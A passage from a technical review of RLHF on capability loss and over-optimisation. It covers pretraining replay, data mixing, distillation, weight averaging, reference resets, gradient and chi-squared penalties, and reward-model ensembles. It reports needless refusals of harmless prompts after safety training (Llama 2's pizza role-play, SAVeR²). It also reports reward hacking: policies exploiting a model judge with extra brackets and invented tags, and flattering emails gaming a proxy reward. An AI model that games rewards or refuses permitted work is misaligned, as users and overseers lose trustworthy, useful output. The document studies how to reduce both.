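The first term is the usual RLHF objective with a KL penalty. The second is ordinary next-token training on passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. Like the SFT loss, it amounts to a forward KL, in this case from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. It therefore also constrains the policy, but on all kinds of text rather than only on responses to customer prompts. This is probably why it repaired capability losses that even a very strong KL penalty could not.

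The researchers tried a range of values for γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 recovered when γ was 20 or more. Raising γ also lowered the reward on validation prompts, but human ratings did not seem to depend much on its exact value, so people may not have noticed or valued some of the lost reward. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

This table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of the performance drop from GPT-3 to PPO that adding pretraining text reversed.

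| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| French to English, with examples | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| French to English, no examples | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| DROP, with examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |

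The mixture reversed most of the loss on every test except DROP without solved examples. Much of the remaining loss there may come from the form of the answers, as with the SFT model. Pretraining text can maintain the underlying ability without teaching an assistant to give answers of only a few words.

The smaller models show the same pattern more strongly. Without examples in the prompt, adding pretraining text left the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuADv2 score almost unchanged (45.37 before, 45.46 after). With examples, the score rose from 48.11 to 58.33, close to GPT-3's 58.86. The recovery in the γ sweep was therefore probably measured on prompts with examples.

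Pretraining text also contains material that developers want the model to forget. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model's share of true answers fell from 54.6% with plain PPO to 29.7% with PPO-ptx, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. The largest model's share fell much less, from 75.5% to 71.2%. The pretraining term, weighted by γ, does not distinguish reading skills from popular misconceptions, so it reinforces both.

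Mixing in pretraining text also became less effective with further training. When the researchers doubled the run to 512,000 responses, with three random seeds, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost its initial lead over GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it on both. They found no benefit from training this model for longer than the standard run. The pretraining text did make training more stable. Runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate, whereas every run without it diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008.

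### More safety data at Meta

A developer can also mix two kinds of alignment data. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes six models trained on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data therefore made up at most about 10% of the mixture. The recipe the paper cites for these models is supervised fine-tuning, although it presents the experiment as part of its work on RLHF.

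Meta scored the responses with its safety and helpfulness reward models. More safety data greatly improved the average safety score, especially by removing the worst responses, while average helpfulness stayed about the same. Meta suggests that the model already had enough helpfulness data.

The average did not show that the model refused more harmless prompts when trained on more safety data. In one test, the model had to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza. With half of the safety data, it played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. With all of it, the model declined to discuss strong opinions "in a professional setting" and scored 0.04. Such refusals affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, too few to change the average. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas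 Crack".

Because the amount of helpfulness data never changed, the experiment can't show what would happen if safety data replaced some of it. It also measured helpfulness rather than translation or mathematics, so it provides little evidence about general capability loss.

Adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data can also reduce needless refusals. *SAVeR²*, a method for training reasoning models to be safe, included such prompts and rewarded the model for answering them. The average refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. The original model had refused 4.7% of these prompts, so the extra data removed a little over half of the increase in refusals that followed safety training.

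### Company documents and chat

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) tests the effect of the share of general data more directly. The lab wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of internal company documents without getting worse at following instructions. It had no access to Qwen3's pretraining text, so it took prompts from the public Tülu 3 dataset and had Qwen3-8B answer them. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the documents and these chat answers, mixed in different proportions.

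| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

A 30% share of chat data prevented most of the loss but lowered the score on the document questions by seven points. No mixture kept the original 85%, and neither did training on chat answers alone.

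This last result is surprising because the average gradient over a policy's own samples is zero. But a single batch is a small sample, and SFT makes every token in it more likely, including tokens that were already likely enough. After a few updates the model has changed, and the stored answers no longer quite match what it would write. The lab confirmed the effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which made instruction-following worse at every practical learning rate.

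The lab then restored most of the lost ability with on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a second model (the teacher) gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero and the token causes no change. A student that already matches its teacher therefore does not change, unlike a model fine-tuned on its own answers.

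The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, so the procedure amounts to a reverse KL penalty with no reward, applied to general chat prompts instead of the new task's prompts. It raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%. The score on document questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no documents. The lab calls this positive transfer. Plausibly, the model had already learned the facts and became better at answering questions about them.

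### Which answers to replay

Thinking Machines Lab found that mixing Qwen3-8B's own chat answers into its training data preserved its abilities better than mixing in answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. To examine the choice of answers more closely, Shi and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune three models of about 4 billion parameters on facts from technical documents or recent biomedical articles.

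Without replay, scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 28.1 points. As with InstructGPT, the damage was in written answers. The typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. Accuracy on MMLU, which the researchers scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points.

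Their remedy is to save the original model's answers to 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a forward KL penalty keeps the new model's next-token probabilities close to the original's throughout those answers. They compared this with applying the same penalty to other text, and with ordinary next-token training on the saved answers. All figures here are percentage points, averaged over three models and two subjects.

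| What the run replays or penalises | Fall in general scores | Fall in IFEval | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| Penalty on the new factual answers | 20.6 | 43.3 | 14.0 |
| Penalty on text the model wrote with no prompt | 9.2 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| Training on a dataset's answers to general prompts | 7.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| Training on the model's own answers to general prompts | 3.1 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
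| Penalty on the model's own answers to general prompts | 2.4 | 2.6 | 15.5 |

This is good evidence, at least for supervised training, that a KL penalty works when it covers the right prompts. The penalty on the new answers did little to preserve instruction-following, while the same penalty on general instructions prevented nearly all the damage. The penalty on the new answers covered about a tenth as many tokens, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison with unprompted text doesn't have this problem, because both versions covered the same number of tokens.

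The last two rows are also relevant to Thinking Machines Lab's explanation for why models forget when they train on their own answers. The penalty avoids the noise from sampling single tokens because it uses the original model's full probabilities, but it reduced the average fall by only 0.7 points more. In these short runs of 300 steps, sampling noise seems to have mattered much less than the choice of answers.

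Raising the weight on replay from 0.25 to 4 reduced forgetting in Qwen3-4B only slightly, and the model lost a quarter of its gain on new facts. The benchmarks tested instruction-following, mathematics, code and academic knowledge, and the replayed prompts covered the same areas. It is still unknown whether replay also protects abilities missing from the mixture, such as handling very long documents.

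### Weighing several rewards

When a run combines tasks with different rewards, the developer also has to weigh the rewards against each other. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, using models that read both images and text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a question describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Its scores on most of their other benchmarks improved, so the forgetting was fairly narrow.

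The RECAP method replays general data during the reasoning run. Some of this data has a verifiable reward, such as how well the region a model marks in an image overlaps with the correct one. The rest is used for ordinary supervised training. In its experiments, some rewards converged up to three times faster than others. The model learned the required answer format within about 50 steps, while its accuracy on reasoning problems kept fluctuating. If the reward weights are fixed, the format reward keeps its full share of the objective long after the model has learned the format.

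RECAP therefore recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each objective $k$, let $\mu_k$ be its average loss over the latest window of steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ its average over the window before, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much the loss varied across both. With $K$ objectives, the weights are

$$c_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k},\qquad i_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}.$$

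An objective that has settled has $c=1$ and $i=0$. One that fluctuates without improving might have $c=1$ and $i=0.3$, about the value the researchers report for reasoning accuracy. At their default of $T=5$, the fluctuating objective gets $e^{0.06}$, or 1.06, times the weight of the settled one, which seems too small a difference to have much effect.

The rule can also lower the weight of a general skill as the model starts to forget it, even though the method is meant to prevent forgetting. The paper describes a high $c$ as a sign of slow convergence, but by its definition $c$ is high when the loss is falling quickly. When the model starts to forget a skill, the loss on that skill rises. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 gives $c=0.8$, which lowers the skill's weight unless the instability term offsets this.

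The results are nevertheless good. This table compares training on reasoning alone with three kinds of replay: equal weights, equal weights plus a KL penalty (β = 0.01), and RECAP.

| Benchmark | Original | Reasoning only | Equal weights | Equal weights and KL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (finding regions) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
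| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic questions) | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

Replay with equal weights restored the LISA score but lost some of the gain in mathematics. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the LISA score further and lowered the reasoning scores. RECAP matched the mathematics score of reasoning-only training and improved on the original LISA score.

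In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and only verifiable rewards, RECAP beat equal weights on all six benchmarks. It also matched or beat a method that trains many trial models to choose a mixture. The evidence for replay is strong here, but it is weaker for this particular weighting rule, because the benefit is hard to reconcile with such small differences in weight. Testing the rule at several values of $T$, with repeated runs, would help explain the benefit.

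### When gradients conflict

Replay with equal weights may have reduced mathematics performance in Phan and colleagues' experiments simply because reasoning problems made up less of each batch. Two objectives can also conflict directly, when an update that improves one makes the other worse. More training can make up for the smaller share of reasoning problems, but it doesn't remove a conflict between objectives.

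The *SAVeR²* researchers tried to remove this conflict between safety and reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the safety loss changes the reasoning loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$, so reasoning gets worse when the inner product is negative. In that case the method replaces the safety gradient with

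$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

which is the closest vector to $g_s$ that does not conflict with $g_r$. For example, if $g_s=(1,-3)$ and $g_r=(1,1)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(2,-2)$, at right angles to $g_r$. Its squared length is 8, compared with 10 before, so most of the safety update survives. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would survive.

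To keep more of the safety update, the method also selects the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with that update. This seems risky, because safety training is most likely to damage performance on the problems it leaves out. The guarantee also covers only small steps and the reasoning data in the run, and it assumes plain gradient steps, whereas optimisers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight separately.

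The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning. Programs checked its mathematics and code, and GPT-4o graded its safety using written guidance. (The paper calls the safety rewards verifiable too, but they are a model's judgements.) Removing parts of the method gave these results:

| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.8 | 39.8 |
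| No general reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| General data, no gradient correction | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 |

The gradient correction eliminated the safety tax on mathematics but not on coding, so the results only partly support the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated it. The model's LiveCodeBench score was still six points lower than before safety training. The scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which means the model solved about two more problems with the correction than without it, but about ten fewer than before safety training. Its average across five general benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the averages for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose slightly.

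In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also see conflicting training signals as a weakness of data mixing. They prefer to train separate models and merge their weights.

### Joint training, separate stages and distillation

Laboratories that want one model to be good at chat, code and mathematics can train it on all three together or on one after another. According to VESSL AI, an infrastructure company, joint reinforcement learning can improve performance in one domain while worsening it in another, and sequential training causes the model to lose ability in earlier domains.

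There is strong evidence that sequential training causes forgetting, including from Qwen3 models that got worse at mathematics during chat training. The evidence that joint training causes interference is more mixed, because it is hard to separate conflict from dilution. Phan and colleagues point to MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which stayed close to its starting point on tasks other than reasoning. They suspect this is because it was trained on several kinds of reward at once, but its developers have not published how they sampled or weighted those rewards.

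In joint training, too, it matters whether a mixing ratio counts prompts or tokens. According to VESSL AI, when Meituan built LongCat-Flash-Thinking in 2025, chat responses ended within a few thousand tokens, while some coding solutions ran to nearly fifty thousand. A batch with equal numbers of chat and coding prompts could therefore consist mostly of coding tokens.

Many laboratories now use on-policy distillation to combine skills. They train a specialist model for each domain in parallel, then train one student on its own responses with the specialists as teachers. VESSL AI describes this as the common pattern in laboratories' 2026 reports. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialists this way. Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were also trained with on-policy distillation, though Qwen3's developers used it mainly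 to train small models from large ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

Cost is a large part of distillation's appeal, so its wide adoption is only weak evidence that it preserves abilities better than joint training does. Distillation is also a form of mixing, because the student is trained on every domain in the same run and the developer still has to decide how many prompts to take from each.

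## Other ways to limit the damage

Most of the remaining remedies are meant to reduce over-optimisation by changing the reference policy, the update rule, the divergence or the reward model. The main exception is weight averaging, which is meant to restore general abilities.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Let $\theta_0$ be the model's weights before RLHF and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The averaged model is

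$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

This requires no further training, and a developer can try many values of α on a single finished run.

Moving the weights halfway from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ can cause much less than half of the loss in general ability. Suppose that ability is highest at $\theta_0$ and reward is highest at $\theta$, and that each falls with the square of the distance from its peak. The averaged model then keeps $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain in reward and suffers only $\alpha^2$ of the loss in ability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 75% of the gain and 25% of the loss. Stopping a run early would have the same effect if training moved the weights in a straight line, so these assumptions don't explain why averaging might be better than early stopping.

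Lin and colleagues compared averaging with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. They collected the best responses from a full run of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then retrained the starting model on them with each remedy added. The remedies included penalties on changes to the weights and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each weight update to a few directions. They also tried distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, and stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds. All of these reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward. At a given level of reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all of them.

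Averaging also beat a KL penalty in PPO runs, at β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat but sacrificed more reward. The researchers could not test weaker penalties properly because the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward.

For replay, the researchers added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so even the largest mixture replayed about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.

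Replaying pretraining text during fine-tuning reversed most of InstructGPT's capability losses, but OpenAI also multiplied the gradient from that text by 27.8. Lin and colleagues varied only the amount of text. Their result is good evidence that averaging model parameters works better than replay without a multiplier, but replay with a well-chosen multiplier might do better.

### Averaging some layers more than others

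Lin and colleagues also divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They explain this using a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features, any of which can fail. Two models trained separately rely on partly different features, so their average is less likely to fail, provided both tasks can use those features. Early layers represent things like word meaning, which a model needs for both emails and translation. The explanation is plausible, but they proved it only for a one-layer classifier.

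The improved method gives each group of layers its own averaging weight α while keeping the average α fixed. It chooses the values that make the averaged model most likely to produce the RLHF model's high-reward responses, so it needs no data on the abilities it is meant to protect. This gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than a single α. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension.

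They also applied averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The higher win rate is weak evidence that averaging may also undo a little over-optimisation. These gains are small, and the comparison doesn't include the model's scores before DPO, so it can't show how far averaging reversed the original loss.

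The paper recommends α = 0.2 and reports that this value reduced the loss of ability without hurting alignment. Under its formula, the RLHF weights make up only a fifth of the average, which would keep just 36% of the reward gain in the simple picture above. Developers should probably test several values instead of copying this one.

Little evidence comes from models much larger than these. Yang and colleagues merged models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and their best method beat data mixing by 2% to 5%. They were testing ways to combine alignment goals, so their result doesn't show whether averaging restores abilities such as translation. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies merging to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4's calibration got worse after RLHF.

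### Resetting the reference policy

A developer can replace the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, this should only weaken the KL penalty. Each completed round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. In the email example, one round at β = 2 raises the flattering email's share from 1% to 6%. A second round raises it to 27%, the same as one run at β = 1, and after four rounds it reaches 91%.

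Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with summaries of Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run without resets at β = 0.06, as the theory predicts. But its gold reward was significantly higher. This table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries:

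| Policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Measurements during training support the paper's explanation that resets keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Longer rounds gave better results but required more computation.

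Another reason may be that the researchers put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator (K3) gives a wrong gradient once the policy is far from the reference. Each reset reduces that distance to zero, where the gradient is nearly correct. Repeating the comparison with the penalty in the reward would show how much this matters.

Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest the effect was small because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They measured only the tasks they trained on, so their results provide no evidence about general capability loss. Resets let the policy move further from its starting point, so there is little reason to expect them to protect other abilities.

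### Penalising large gradients

The same researchers propose dropping the KL penalty and penalising the size of the gradient instead. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $g(\theta)$ its gradient, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(\theta)\|^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

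$$\gamma\,\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon\, g(\theta)) - g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The method uses the same responses to compute both gradients, so it adds little computing time. In one set of runs, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. If one peak is ten times as sharp as another, its gradient at the same distance from the top is ten times as large, and the penalty is a hundred times as large. The gradient is zero at the exact top of either peak, so training can still end on a sharp one, but the penalty makes it harder to reach.

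The argument that flat peaks are safer has three steps. First, the penalty favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the reward. Second, around such weights, similar responses should get similar proxy rewards. Third, if the true reward also changes slowly between similar responses, then a reward model that scores two similar responses very differently must be wrong about them. Suppose two emails are identical except for one compliment. Their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the minimum possible by at least

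$$2\,\big(\sigma(3)-\sigma(0.5)\big)^2\,p \;\approx\; 0.22\,p.$$

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy is Gaussian and that the proxy reward is smooth. None of these assumptions describes a language model well. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Responses at a flat peak can also be bad. If a reward model gave every long, flattering email the same high score, the penalty would not discourage them, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge.

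The results are better than these assumptions suggest. The first three rows of this table show win rates on general instructions with a learned reward model, judged by the model that supplied the training preferences. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, where either a small language model or a program scored correctness.

| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
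| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the model judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every row and in two repeats of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with a reward model. But in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty (42.4% against 40.2%).

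The researchers tuned both penalties in the reward-model experiments but neither in the mathematics experiments, so the large gains against a model judge may partly reflect a poor choice of β. As with resets, they tested the gradient penalty only for its effect on over-optimisation. The gradient penalty doesn't limit how far the policy moves, so a developer who replaces the KL penalty with it would need another way to protect general abilities.

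### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

This penalises rare exploits far more heavily. For example, raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% of the policy's output incurs a larger penalty than doubling the courteous email's share from 29% to 58%.

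| Change | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Rare response, from 0.0001% to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Courteous email, from 29% to 58% | 0.18 | 0.41 |

A KL penalty is larger for the useful change than for the exploit. A chi-squared penalty is about 250 times as large for the exploit as for the useful change.

If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

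where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's share now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. In the email example, this makes a large difference:

| Penalty | Plain | Courteous | Flattering | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 1.12 |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 1.44 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 0.15 |
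| Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 24% | 68% | 8% | 1.60 |

The two kinds of β aren't equivalent, but chi-squared also does better when each penalty has its best setting, with gold reward peaking at 1.76 compared with 1.32 for KL. However, the example favours chi-squared because the good response is common and the bad one is rare. If the rare email were excellent instead, chi-squared would limit its probability just as strongly.

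Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a more general argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). The chi-squared divergence equals $C^2-1$, where $C$ is the factor from the earlier bound on how much a policy's drift can amplify the reward model's error. Penalising this divergence therefore makes training pessimistic about responses for which the reward model has little data. They prove that, with a suitable β, their method does nearly as well as any policy the comparisons cover well. They don't know how to choose the best β from the data alone.

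Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They keep the logarithm because chi-squared alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of DPO. In the email example, chi-squared alone reduces the plain email's probability to zero once β falls to 0.33.

The chi-squared penalty is harder to use with long responses. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that each become 1.2 times as likely, the log-ratio used by KL is 18 nats, but the probability ratio used by chi-squared is about 80 million. An ordinary change in style could therefore lead to an enormous penalty, and a few samples would dominate any estimate of it. This is one reason χPO clips extreme values.

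Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested a chi-squared penalty in PPO. They start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho$ on the reference policy's responses. If $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ are a policy's gains over the reference, in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

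In the email example, ρ is 0.57. For the chi-squared policy at β = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.09 points of gold reward, and the actual gain is 0.16. Whenever the guaranteed gain is positive, the policy must be better than the reference, but it may still be over-optimised, because a policy can be well past its peak and still be better than the model it started from.

In their RLHF experiment, the reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the penalties could easily be noise. The experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL. It didn't include early stopping.

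Chi-squared may be more useful for agents that take many actions in a row. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising unusual combinations of glucose levels and actions improved on the reference policy, while penalising unusual actions alone did not. Both results held for either divergence, so the choice of what to penalise mattered more than the choice of divergence. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response.

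### Combining several reward models

The methods so far leave the reward model's mistakes in place and try to keep the policy from exploiting them. An ensemble tries to detect the mistakes by comparing several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Here is an invented example with three reward models:

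| Email | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattering, one model objects | 5, 5, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Flattering, no model objects | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both pessimistic rules reject the flattering email if one model gives it a low score, but averaging does not. Taking the lowest score can also reject good responses, because a single model may score them too low. No rule helps when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely to be common because ensemble members usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model.

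Shared errors also limit the value of adding more models. In the earlier Gaussian example, where quality and error have equal variances, quality accounts for half of a high score. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging three of them raises this share to 60%, and averaging more can't raise it above 67%.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that uses less compute, a single reward model with three output layers. The policy and the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-output model largely avoided this fall and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. Its outputs share every other layer, so they should share more errors than separate models do. The similar performance suggests that the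 separate models' errors were also much alike, though one experiment can't establish this.

### More robust reward models

Another approach is to change how the reward model learns. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so it does little to keep individual scores in a sensible range. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace poor performance on unfamiliar responses to internal states that vary widely in size, which can produce extreme scores. They add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. This restrains extreme scores only indirectly, because scores of +10 and −10 also sum to zero.

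Their 8-billion-parameter reward models were more than 5% more accurate on a difficult preference benchmark. When the researchers trained policies against these models, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%. The shorter responses are encouraging because length is one of the features that policies most often exploit.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

New human judgements can correct mistakes that every existing reward model shares. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the usual procedure, which repeats the whole RLHF cycle with new comparisons each time.

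The email example shows why comparisons from the current policy are informative. When the reference policy writes both emails in each pair, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs have exactly one flattering email. When the current policy writes them and 27% of its emails are flattering, about 390 pairs do. If people dislike flattery, the next reward model's training data will contain plenty of evidence of it.

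Huang, Zhan and colleagues point to several studies in which feedback collected during training reduced over-optimisation, but note that it is often too expensive to gather. The size of the benefit is less certain, since Gao and colleagues did not test the large gain that their formula predicts. New comparisons also can't correct the labellers' own preferences. If labellers enjoy the flattering emails, another round of judgements will only reinforce the reward model's high scores for flattery.
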